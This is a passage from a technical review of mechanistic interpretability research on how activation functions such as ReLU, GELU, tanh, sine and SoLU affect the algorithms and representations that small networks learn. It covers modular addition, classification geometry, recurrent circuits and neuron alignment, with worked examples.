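3. Average over each set and encode the results in superposition again. This is also linear.
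4. Use further ReLU steps to turn values near 0 into exactly 0 and values near 1 into exactly 1.

Steps 2 and 4 need ReLU to give exact results. Because the results are exact, Adler and Shavit can chain these blocks to any depth without accumulating errors. The basic version allows two active inputs, and the resources required grow exponentially with that number.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem implies that GELU can also replace ReLU here without extra neurons, though the outputs are then approximate. Adler and Shavit note that the two bounds are close, so alternatives such as quadratic activations "cannot yield much benefit" in neuron count on these tasks. They leave open whether such alternatives would help more on other problems.

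### What trained networks learn

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained one-layer ReLU networks to compute all pairwise ANDs of 100 features, of which three were typically active. In the trained networks, every neuron took input from every feature, with a weight of roughly 0.1 or −0.25, whereas Hänni and colleagues' first construction uses sparse connections.

For any pair of features, this creates four classes of neurons. Class A has the high weight for both features, C has the low weight for both, and B1 and B2 have one of each. The network computes the AND as 4·(A + C − B1 − B2), where each letter stands for the average activation in that class. If neither feature is active, all four averages are equal and cancel. If one is active, A cancels one of the B classes and C cancels the other. The result is nonzero only if both are active.

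These cancellations hold for any activation function, apart from noise from other active features. With Newgas's illustrative weights and a bias of 0.05, the remainder is 0.25 for ReLU and 0.095 for GELU, so a GELU network would need a multiplier of about 10.5 instead of 4, or larger read weights. The circuit is therefore a good candidate for surviving a change of activation function, but whether training would find it with GELU is untested here. Even with ReLU, training began to favour degenerate solutions once ten or more of the 100 features were active.

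Another trained example turned out to be misleading. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. It did better than a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, and this seemed to require computation in superposition. But Braun and colleagues themselves suspected that the network might be doing something subtly different.

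*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traced the advantage to the network's residual connection, which passed through a random embedding that slightly mixed the inputs. As a result, the neurons were effectively learning ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a mixing matrix. The advantage disappeared without M, and a network trained with M lost it as soon as Bhagat and colleagues fine-tuned the network on clean targets. They couldn't fully explain the trained solution, but these tests are strong evidence that the network was exploiting the mixing.

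The same task can produce computation in superposition under a different loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and minimised the fourth power of the error instead of its square. The fourth power favours many small errors over a few large ones. Twelve errors of 0.3 add up to slightly more than one error of 1 when squared, but only about a tenth as much when raised to the fourth power.

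The network then handled all 100 inputs about equally well, and its fourth-power loss was about 28 times lower than that of the solution that ignores half of them. Each input had a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codes. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activation values onto another input's code neurons, the largest output switched from the first input's to the second's in every case tested. This is good evidence that the network uses the codes to compute its outputs. The network also shrank its outputs to about 81% of their correct values, which limits interference.

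In this experiment, ReLU is both the neurons' activation function and the function they must compute. If GELU neurons replaced the ReLU ones and the targets stayed the same, the network would have to approximate ReLU as well as share neurons between features, and either could cause a worse result. Newgas's AND task would allow a fairer comparison, since its targets don't favour any activation function.

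## Do networks with different activations learn the same algorithm for modular addition?

Small networks trained on modular addition learn nearly the same algorithm with ReLU, GELU, SiLU or a quadratic activation function. Their neurons become periodic in the inputs, and one rule relates each neuron's read weights to its write weights. The activation function changes how accurately the neurons multiply, how many neurons the network needs and the exact shape of the weights. Tanh seems to need a variant of the algorithm, and a sine activation allows a much simpler algorithm.

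Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, as on a clock face. Like those of Newgas's AND task, its targets favour neither ReLU nor GELU. On this task, researchers have trained networks that differ only in their activation function.

### The Fourier method

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer ReLU transformer trained on this task. They were studying grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later gets new ones right. The trained network turns addition into rotation around a circle:

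1. Represent a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/p, and the whole number k is the frequency.
2. Combine them with the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. Add the scores from a few frequencies and pick the highest.

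Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, so the right answer is 2. At frequency 1, the product of the cosines is 0.20 and the product of the sines is 0.42. Their difference is −0.22, which is also cos(2w), as it should be. The scores are:

| Frequencies used | c = 2 | c = 1 or 3 | c = 0 or 4 | c = 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

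One frequency is enough to rank the right answer first, and the others increase its margin over the wrong answers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues' networks used between three and eight frequencies.

The trigonometric identities contain products, which a weighted sum can't compute. Attention can multiply, but a plain feed-forward network has to use its activation function to produce them.

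### Multiplying with a square

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down explicit weights for a two-layer network whose activation function is x². Each neuron has one frequency and two phases, α and β, which shift its waves along the number line. Its activation value is

(cos(wa − α) + cos(wb − β))².

Expanding the square gives the product 2cos(wa − α)cos(wb − β), which equals cos(w(a + b) − α − β) + cos(w(a − b) − α + β). The neuron's write weight for answer c is cos(wc − α − β). If many neurons have random phases, the terms that still depend on α or β average out across them, leaving a multiple of cos(w(a + b − c)). The construction therefore depends on the phase rule that the phase of the write weights is the sum of the two read phases.

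Gromov found similar weights in trained networks and called the experimental results "only mildly sensitive to the choice of activation function". *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) notes that the construction holds in the infinite-width limit.

Several theoretical results may explain why training finds these weights. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that this kind of solution has the largest possible margin, meaning the biggest gap between the correct score and the best wrong one for weights of a given size. The proof measures size with an unusual norm rather than the one used in ordinary weight decay. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Swaroop, Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) proved a similar result for polynomial activation functions. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues,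 2025) described how a quadratic network picks up Fourier components step by step. All these results depend on activation functions that multiply exactly, so they don't explain how a ReLU layer does modular addition.

### A ReLU layer as numerical integration

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained the ReLU case. They studied one-layer transformers with p = 59 and constant attention, which simply averages the representations of a and b. Each neuron therefore applies the same read weights to both numbers. Apart from a constant, a neuron with phase φ has the pre-activation

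cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2cos(w(a − b)/2)·cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ).

The factor with a − b is the same for every neuron of that frequency, so we can set it aside for now. The write weight for c is cos(wc + 2φ), which is the phase rule again with both read phases equal. The layer adds up the neurons' contributions, and if their phases are spread around the circle, this sum approximates an integral:

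∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ))·cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔·cos(w(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π.

Each neuron acts as one rectangle under the curve. The neuron's phase determines the rectangle's position and height, and the size of its weights determines the width.

The integral works because a ReLU applied to a cosine produces harmonics, which are waves at multiples of the original frequency:

ReLU(cos θ) = 1/π + ½·cos θ + (2/3π)·cos 2θ − (2/15π)·cos 4θ + …

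The write weights contain 2φ, so the integral keeps only the cos 2θ term. Doubling the angle turns (a + b)/2 into a + b, which is the quantity the network needs.

In the model that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the write phase was almost exactly twice the read phase, and the phases were roughly evenly spaced. The pattern held in another 150 transformers. Yip and colleagues also used the integral to bound the layer's error without running the layer on every pair of inputs. This bound is much stronger evidence than a good fit to a few neurons.

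The same reasoning covers other activation functions, since it depends only on whether f(cos θ) contains a cos 2θ term. Squaring cos θ gives only this term and a constant, so five neurons with evenly spaced phases compute the integral exactly, while five ReLU neurons can be off by almost a tenth of the peak value. GELU and SiLU also produce the term. Odd functions such as tanh and x³ don't, because adding half a turn to θ reverses the sign of f(cos θ) but leaves cos 2θ unchanged.

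In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo 23, then replaced ReLU with other functions without changing the weights. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x², x⁴, x⁸, eˣ and ln(1 + e^(2x)). It fell to 4.1% with x and 3.6% with x³, which is no better than guessing. The network had far more neurons than it needed and had seen every pair in training, so a narrower one might lose more accuracy when ReLU is replaced.

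### Changing only the activation function

In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 97, changing only the activation function and using three random starts for each. Each network had one hidden layer of 256 neurons. Swaroop then rebuilt each network from its frequencies and phases alone, using ideal square waves as read weights, cosines as write weights and no biases.

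| Activation function | Test accuracy | Periodic neurons | Fit to the phase rule (1 is perfect) | Accuracy when rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 100.0% | 233 | 0.999 | 99.9% |
| GELU | 99.9% | 228 | 1.000 | 99.7% |
| SiLU | 99.4% | 242 | 0.999 | 99.5% |
| Quadratic | 99.6% | 151 | 0.940 | 100.0% |
| tanh | 99.6% | 251 | 0.048 | 0.8% |

This is the most direct evidence that networks learn the same algorithm with GELU or SiLU as with ReLU. The structure also appears early with all three activations. When the ReLU networks had just memorised their training data, they got almost every new pair wrong, but the rebuilt versions already scored 85%. At the same stage, the rebuilt GELU and SiLU networks scored 88% and 79%.

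Rebuilding the weights tests the frequencies and the phase rule but little else. Square waves work even in networks that never learned them, so a high score is weak evidence of the weights' exact shape.

The quadratic networks fit the phase rule better than the table suggests. The read weights of about 47% of their neurons were close to zero, and excluding those neurons raises the fit above 0.999. He and colleagues saw a related problem with a quadratic activation, where the neurons whose phases start out best aligned grow much faster than the others.

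In the tanh networks, the phase rule held only up to a half-turn shift, with a fit of 0.967 when such shifts were allowed. Swaroop leaves the reason open, but biases could explain it. A tanh neuron with a negative bias operates where the curve bends upwards, so it produces a positive cos 2θ term. A positive bias makes the term negative, which a half-turn shift in the write weights can correct. This would also explain why the rebuilt tanh networks failed, since they had no biases.

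Other comparisons measured how readily networks generalise rather than what they compute. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, found that ReLU networks needed stronger regularisation to grok than networks with quadratic activations. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) trained the shape of the activation function, and on almost every arithmetic task, networks with the trained activation learned faster than ReLU networks, reached higher test accuracy, or did both.

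### Width and the shape of the weights

Swaroop also built networks by hand, with random phases and no training, and measured their accuracy at different widths:

| Neurons | ReLU, cosine read weights | ReLU, square-wave read weights | Quadratic, cosine read weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 13% | 19% | 62% |
| 64 | 37% | 44% | 96% |
| 128 | 75% | 80% | 99.97% |
| 256 | 97.9% | 98.5% | 100% |

ReLU needs about three times as many neurons as the square activation for the same accuracy, because each ReLU neuron contributes less signal relative to its noise. Swaroop divides a neuron's average contribution to the correct score by the standard deviation of that contribution and gets 0.28 for ReLU, 0.49 for the square activation, and 0.82 for a bilinear neuron that multiplies a wave in a by a wave in b. The required width is inversely proportional to the square of this ratio, so a bilinear layer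 should need only about an eighth as many neurons as a ReLU layer. Swaroop didn't train gated or bilinear networks, so we don't know whether trained ones would need that few.

Trained networks need fewer neurons than these constructions. Swaroop's ReLU networks reached high accuracy with 96 neurons, while a hand-built network of that width reaches at most 65%. Training evidently finds better phases than random ones.

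The read weights of the trained ReLU networks looked more like square waves than cosines, and Swaroop found this shape only with ReLU. Square waves also do slightly better than cosines in the hand-built ReLU networks and worse in the quadratic ones, which may be why training moves ReLU networks towards them.

A square wave consists of a cosine plus its odd harmonics. In a perfect square wave, the third harmonic is 0.33 times as strong as the main cosine and the fifth is 0.20 times as strong. Swaroop measured at most 0.22 and 0.07, so the trained waves are only roughly square. By contrast, He et al. describe their ReLU weights as cosines, but when they started each neuron with a single frequency, small third and fifth harmonics appeared in the read weights during training. The square-wave and cosine descriptions probably differ in degree, and the training set-ups differed too. Extra frequencies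 in a ReLU neuron don't necessarily mean that it has several functions.

### A periodic activation function

A network with a sine activation doesn't need products, and its periodicity comes from the activation function instead of the weights. If the read weight for each number j is 2πj/p, the pre-activation is 2π(a + b)/p and the neuron outputs sin(2π(a + b)/p). A second neuron, with its phase shifted by a quarter turn, outputs the cosine.

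*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) proves that two sine neurons can add any fixed number of terms exactly modulo p, and that with biases the same two neurons work for any number of terms. Without biases, 48 neurons can reach at least 99% accuracy for any number of terms when p = 97.

They proved that a ReLU network without biases needs at least (m − p)/(p + 2) neurons to add m terms exactly. This bound is weak, since with p = 97 it rules out nothing for sums of two terms and requires only eight neurons for sums of 811. They also proved a more restrictive result, that no such network, however wide, can be exact for two values of m that leave different remainders when divided by p.

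Huang and Li trained networks of 1,024 neurons on sums of 2 to 19 terms and tested them on sums of up to 811 terms. With enough training data, sine networks were perfect on the training lengths and nearly perfect on much longer sums. ReLU networks did poorly even on the training lengths and fell to chance accuracy on long sums. The results suggest that the sine networks learned something like the direct method, though accuracy alone can't confirm it.

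They also trained one-layer transformers to add three terms, changing only the activation function. The transformer with sine needed much less training data than those with ReLU or GELU, even though GELU is also smooth.

### Clock and pizza

Architecture can change the algorithm even when the activation function stays the same. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the method with true products the Clock and found that similar networks often learned another method, the Pizza. Small changes in width or attention strength could abruptly switch a network from one method to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel.

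The Pizza averages the two inputs' points on the circle, as in Yip and colleagues' transformers. The midpoint lies in the direction of w(a + b)/2 or directly opposite it, and the feed-forward layer doubles the angle. But if a and b are on nearly opposite sides, the midpoint is close to the centre and the signal almost vanishes. The score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c)),

which brings back the factor set aside earlier. For p = 59 and a − b = 29, this factor is 0.03 at frequency 1 but almost exactly 1 at frequency 2. Yip and colleagues found that the networks use this remedy: they have secondary frequencies at twice each main one, which compensate where the main ones fail.

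The factor comes from using the same read weights for both inputs. In Gromov's construction, where each neuron has separate phases for a and b, it averages out, and it does so with ReLU as well. But the activation function does affect how quickly the signal fades:

- With ReLU, halving the pre-activations halves the signal.
- With the square, it divides the signal by four, so the factor becomes cos²(w(a − b)/2).
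- With GELU, going from pre-activations of size 1 to size ½ divides the signal by about 3.6. Larger pre-activations bring GELU closer to ReLU.

He and colleagues show that when a network uses all frequencies equally, the squared factor produces false peaks in the scores at 2a and 2b, each about half as high as the peak at the right answer. For 3 + 5 with p = 23, the true peak is at 8 and the false ones are at 6 and 10. The network still answers correctly because its answer is the number with the highest score.

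### One abstract algorithm?

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In the approximate version, each neuron narrows the answer to a set of numbers that lie close together on the circle at its frequency. Neurons with different frequencies give different sets, and only the right answer is in all of them.

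This needs few frequencies. For p = 113, their theorem guarantees at least a 95% chance that, with six random frequencies, the correct answer's score exceeds every other score by more than a tenth of its own value. The networks they trained, with one to four layers, mostly fit this account. Single-layer networks that received each number as a separate input used all of the roughly p/2 frequencies, but adding a layer or a learned embedding reduced this to a handful. The number of frequencies therefore doesn't reliably show the activation function's effect unless the rest of the design is the same.

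In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further and deny that the two kinds of attention lead to different algorithms. They treat all neurons that share a frequency as one object and find that these objects have equivalent shapes in both architectures. They disagree with Zhong and colleagues largely about how much detail a description of an algorithm should include.

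Replacing ReLU with a quadratic activation changes which inputs activate a single neuron but preserves the abstract algorithm. McCracken and colleagues prove their result for ReLU neurons, which are active only when the inputs lie in the right part of the circle. A quadratic neuron also responds when both inputs are on the opposite side. With p = 60, for example, a neuron that responds to 0 + 0 responds just as strongly to 30 + 30. Both sums equal 0 modulo 60, so the neuron still narrows down the answer in the same way.

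Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining elements such as rotations or rearrangements of a list. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the Fourier analysis to other groups by representing their elements as matrices. McCracken and colleagues report that Dashiell Stander's team later trained networks on rearrangements under identical conditions and concluded that the networks relied on cosets, which are sets of related elements, rather than on matrix multiplication. Since two teams can reach different conclusions about the same kind of network, published accounts of a ReLU and a GELU network may differ because of the analysis rather than the activation function.

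## Does the activation function change how a network represents a task?

The activation function changes how small networks represent a task, even when the networks perform equally well. There may be few algorithms a network can learn for modular addition, but there are more for classification and decision tasks. On these, tanh networks tend to keep mainly the distinctions needed for the task, while ReLU networks keep more detail about the inputs, and the two sometimes learn different circuits. GELU is much more similar to ReLU than tanh is, so these results probably overstate the differences between ReLU and GELU networks.

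### Following the inputs or the targets

In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four random clusters of inputs into two classes, with two clusters in each. The hidden layer can keep all four clusters apart. It can also merge the two in each class, because the task doesn't require distinguishing them.

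They used several measures to see which of these happened:

- Kernel alignment checks whether the same pairs of inputs are similar in two representations. It takes the dot products between all pairs of (centred) vectors in each representation, giving two matrices K₁ and K₂, and computes Tr(K₁K₂)/√(Tr(K₁K₁)·Tr(K₂K₂)). Input alignment compares the hidden layer with the inputs, and target alignment compares it with the correct labels.
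- Decoding of untrained groupings checks whether a linear classifier can separate, say, clusters 1 and 3 from clusters 2 and 4.
- The parallelism score checks whether the direction that separates the classes stays the same when other properties of the input change.
- Cross-condition generalisation trains a linear classifier on part of the inputs, such as cluster 1 against cluster 3, and tests it on the rest.

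If the four clusters are equally far apart, a hidden layer that preserves this arrangement has an input alignment of 1 and a target alignment of 0.58, while a layer that merges the clusters within each class has an input alignment of 0.58 and a target alignment of 1.

Tanh networks scored higher than ReLU networks on target alignment, parallelism and cross-condition generalisation, but lower on input alignment and untrained groupings. These are differences of degree, since a linear classifier could still decode the untrained groupings well from both kinds of network. During training, however, this decoding became easier with ReLU and harder with tanh.

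The size of the difference depends on the task. If each class occupies opposite corners of a square, neither a tanh nor a ReLU network with one hidden layer can form a representation shaped like the targets. As Alleman and colleagues made the classes easier to separate with a straight line, tanh networks switched to such a representation almost at once, while ReLU networks changed gradually. Adding noise to the training inputs made tanh networks behave more like ReLU ones. The same contrast appeared in networks with five or ten hidden layers and in convolutional networks that classified photographs, though its size varied.

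### Why saturation matters

Alleman and colleagues trace the difference to the slope of the activation function. If the write weights are fixed, each training step changes a neuron's read vector w by an amount proportional to

Σ ε_i·f′(w·x_i)·x_i,

where ε_i combines the network's error on input x_i with the neuron's write weight. The slope f′ therefore determines how much influence each input has:

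| Function | Slope at −2 | Slope at −0.5 | Slope at 0.5 | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GELU | −0.09 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 1.09 |
| SiLU | −0.09 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1.09 |
| tanh | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| ReLU capped at 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a neuron that supports the first class starts with a pre-activation of 2 on cluster 1 and −0.5 on cluster 2. With ReLU, only cluster 1 affects the update, so the neuron specialises in that cluster. With tanh, cluster 2 affects the update about eleven times as much as cluster 1, so the neuron's response to cluster 2 catches up with its response to cluster 1, and the neuron comes to represent the class.

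Capping ReLU at 1 made the networks behave almost exactly like tanh networks, even though the capped function is never negative. Shifting ReLU so that it was linear around zero had only a modest effect. The difference between ReLU and tanh networks therefore depends mainly on whether the function saturates in both directions, levelling off for large positive inputs as well as large negative ones.

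GELU and SiLU don't level off for large positive inputs. In the example, cluster 1 has about eight times as much influence as cluster 2 with GELU and four times as much with SiLU, so both should push the neuron towards specialising, as ReLU does. The capped gated units in some recent language models do level off, so this result could matter for them if their inputs often reach the caps.

### What the neurons do

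Kernel alignment is unaffected by rotation, so it can't show how a network's representation is distributed across individual neurons. A layer where each class strongly activates one neuron can have the same kernel, up to scale, as a layer where each class activates half the neurons.

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, found this kind of difference in very wide networks. The kernels looked similar, but the neurons did not:

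- With no activation function, every neuron responded to every class, to varying degrees.
- With a sigmoidal function, large groups of neurons shared a response, such as to the first two classes but not the third.
- With ReLU, three of 500 neurons represented one class each, and the rest carried little information about the classes.

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky's theory assumes a penalty on the write weights that depends on the size of the training set, which is uncommon in practice. They think this may be why earlier researchers had not noticed the pattern. The sigmoidal code also changed when they changed the numerical target for wrong classes, so the activation function alone doesn't determine the code.

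A related difference appears in recurrent networks, which process an input over time and feed their neurons' values back in at the next step. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained such networks on eleven cognitive tasks with either softplus or tanh. They then examined two unrelated tasks, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. For each task, they looked for a part of the network whose removal would impair that task but not the other. Their score also accounts for collateral damage.

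| | Softplus | tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons specialised for one task | 74% | 30% |
| Score when removing neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Score when removing directions found by a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Score when removing directions found by a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh network did keep the tasks partly separate, but in directions that spanned multiple neurons, so examining neurons one at a time would have missed the separation. The softplus result is more relevant to language models, because it shows that neurons can specialise without ReLU's corner or its exact zeros. Still, the evidence covers only one pair of tasks, and Saha and colleagues searched specifically for directions that would separate them.

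### Two circuits for one decision

In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, Tolmachev and Engel (2025) trained recurrent networks of 100 neurons with ReLU, tanh or a steep sigmoid to see whether the computation itself differed. In the main task, a network receives evidence about both motion and colour, each pointing left or right, and a cue indicates which kind of evidence to use.

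To find the circuits, they fitted an eight-node network to each of the ten best large networks of every type. The small network used the same activation function and had to reproduce both the large network's activity and the task's correct outputs. On average, the fits explained 71% to 92% of the variation in activity, depending on network type, and at least 95% of the variation in the target outputs.

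The circuits suppress irrelevant evidence in two ways, depending on the activation function. In ReLU and sigmoid networks, the cue inhibits the nodes that receive the irrelevant evidence. In tanh networks, the cue pushes those nodes up to the flat top of the tanh curve, where more input barely changes their activation. It also pushes the nodes that receive relevant evidence down to the flat bottom, so the two groups cancel at the output until relevant evidence arrives.

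Given these circuits, irrelevant evidence much stronger than any in training should influence ReLU and sigmoid networks but not tanh networks. For example, suppose the cue contributes −1 to an irrelevant ReLU node. Evidence of 0.8 leaves the node at zero, but evidence of 1.5 raises it to 0.5. If the cue instead contributes 3 to an irrelevant tanh node, evidence of 1.5 raises the node only from 0.995 to 0.9998.

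Tolmachev and Engel ran this test on the original networks, and both predictions held. This is good evidence that the circuits describe real differences, because the small networks could have fitted the training data without correctly predicting anything new. It also shows that networks can behave the same way on the inputs they were trained for and differently on others.

The tanh networks probably differed from the others because their circuit relies on negative values to cancel positive ones. Saturation alone doesn't explain the difference, since a sigmoid also levels off in both directions, yet the sigmoid networks used the same circuit as the ReLU networks. A sigmoid is a shifted and rescaled tanh, so with suitable biases a sigmoid network could implement the tanh circuit. But the networks had no biases on this task, and their input and output weights could not be negative, which may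 have contributed to the difference.

GELU could implement the inhibitory circuit with only a small error, since it outputs −0.08 instead of 0 at a pre-activation of −0.2. A single GELU neuron could not replace a tanh node in the other circuit, because GELU does not level off for large positive inputs.

### Shared dynamics

An earlier study supports a more universal view. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, using ReLU and tanh in four recurrent designs. They compared the geometry of the networks' activity and their fixed points, states where a network remains if its input doesn't change.

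In one task, networks had to remember the last signal, +1 or −1, on each of three inputs. They stored the eight possible combinations as eight stable fixed points, and unstable fixed points between them directed activity from one memory to another. The geometry of the activity differed systematically between ReLU and tanh networks, but the fixed points and the routes connecting them were very similar. In a second task, networks had to produce a sine wave of a requested frequency. They also shared a solution here, with one fixed point at the centre of each oscillation.

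The third task resembled the motion and colour task, except that the network had to add up the relevant evidence over time. Here the fixed-point maps did group by activation function, although the networks integrated the evidence in broadly the same way.

Tolmachev and Engel object that such a map leaves out where the fixed points lie. Two networks can have the same map but different circuits, and therefore respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. This could happen in the memory task, where one tanh neuron can store one signal by itself. If the neuron feeds its value back with a weight of 2, it settles at either 0.96 or −0.96. A single ReLU neuron cannot hold two stable values in this way, so a ReLU network needs several neurons for each signal.

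Differences in geometry between networks with different activation functions may not come entirely from training. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that trained ReLU networks were on average more similar to untrained ReLU networks than to tanh networks, so the differences they measured partly reflected the activation function's direct effect on activity rather than anything the networks had learned. Tolmachev and Engel also saw differences in activity before training, but training made them larger. The fixed points of their untrained networks were largely indistinguishable, which makes it more convincing that the differences after training were learned.

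### Alignment with the neurons

Elhage and colleagues argued that an activation function that acts on each neuron separately makes features more likely to align with neurons. In two sets of experiments, George Bird changed the function's special directions. Both used autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it.

In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) applied tanh along directions other than the neuron axes. One network had 24 neurons but 48 such directions. Bird rotated a narrow cone through the activation space and counted how many activation vectors fell inside it. After training, the vectors clustered around the tanh directions or midway between them, and did not align with the neuron axes.

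The second set, in Bird's *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), included a function with no special directions. This function, isotropic tanh, changes a vector's length from |x| to tanh|x| without changing its direction. It maps (2, 0) to (0.96, 0), as ordinary tanh does. If we first rotate (2, 0) by 45 degrees, isotropic tanh still gives an output of length 0.96, but ordinary tanh gives one of length 1.26.

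In networks trained on small photographs, the hidden vectors gathered into narrow beams with ordinary tanh, mostly along the neuron axes or diagonal to them, but were usually spread much more smoothly with isotropic tanh. Bird also counted the vectors close to each plane through two neuron axes and added up the counts. Late in training, the total was typically about 200,000 with ordinary tanh and 2,000 with isotropic tanh.

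No activation function came before the layer Bird measured, so tanh could not have produced the beams directly by squashing the values. Training must have moved the earlier weights to suit the later function. The contrast also appeared with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. Alignment therefore requires neither saturation nor exact zeros, and GELU should encourage it too, though we can't tell from these experiments how strongly.

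Bird suggests that interpretable neurons and even superposition may be consequences of activation functions that act on each neuron separately. The evidence supports this better for the alignment of features with neuron axes than for features in general. Some isotropic networks also formed clusters, but these mostly lay away from the neuron axes, and Bird attributes them to the data. The networks were small, and much of the evidence is density plots judged by eye.

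### Do different networks learn the same features?

Some evidence suggests that separately trained networks have similar individual neurons. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared image classifiers with different random starts, designs and training data, and found that their neuron axes matched better than chance. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023), however, concludes that the choice of axes matters but that no single set is necessary for the same accuracy. The designs in the first study, ResNet and VGG, normally use ReLU. Bird's results suggest that sharing the same kind of activation function could partly explain the match, so similarity among ReLU networks is weak evidence that a tanh network would have the same neurons.

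Findings about what information a network represents hold up better across activation functions than findings about how it arranges that information. Alleman and colleagues could decode the same groupings from tanh and ReLU networks, and Saha and colleagues found separate tasks in both of their networks. A probe could therefore find the same feature in two networks that arrange it differently and use it in different circuits.

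None of these studies trained networks with GELU, and tanh and sigmoid are poor substitutes for it. One way to compare the functions is to ask how much of the variation in ReLU's output each can reproduce after the best scaling and shift, if pre-activations follow a standard normal distribution:

| Function | Share of ReLU's variation reproduced |
|---|---|
| GELU | 99% |
| SiLU | 98% |
| Softplus | 92% |
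| No activation function | 73% |
| tanh | 68% |
| Steep sigmoid used by Tolmachev and Engel | 56% |

By this measure, tanh is further from ReLU than having no activation function. But a similar curve doesn't guarantee a similar circuit, and Tolmachev and Engel point out that a small change in the function could in principle cause an abrupt change in the solution. The steep sigmoid has the curve least similar to ReLU's, yet it led to the same circuit on the main task. It is more informative that GELU, like ReLU, keeps growing for large inputs and stays close to zero for negative ones, since both properties were important in these experiments.

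Gated units share only the first of these properties, unless they are capped. Like tanh neurons, they can take large negative values, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. The comparisons between ReLU and tanh therefore give less reason to expect ReLU-like circuits in SwiGLU networks than in GELU networks.

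## What changes when a language model is retrained with a different activation function?

Retraining a language model with a different activation function changes how many neurons contribute to a prediction and how well a neuron's weights reveal its inputs. The best-supported difference is that far fewer neurons contribute in ReLU models than in GELU models. The other differences are less certain because the most detailed comparison changed the attention layers as well as the activation function.

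### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make language models more interpretable by replacing GELU with SoLU, the function that later appeared in the toy-model experiments. For a layer with pre-activations x₁, x₂ and so on, SoLU gives neuron i the value

x_i·e^(x_i)/(e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + …).

The pre-activations (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a signal on one neuron passes through almost unchanged. But (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), so a signal spread over four neurons loses three quarters of its strength. This should make the network more likely to give each feature its own neuron.

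The team trained pairs of models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. For five model sizes, some team members judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model they came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 60% of SoLU neurons were interpretable by this standard, compared with about 35% of baseline neurons. At 64 layers, 42% of SoLU neurons and 33% of baseline neurons were, a difference of about five neurons in 60, which could easily be due to chance.

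SoLU alone made the models perform like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a LayerNorm, which rescales a vector to a standard size, directly after SoLU. The models then performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

The repair also undid part of the change. SoLU divides every value in the layer by the same sum, and LayerNorm removes any common factor, so

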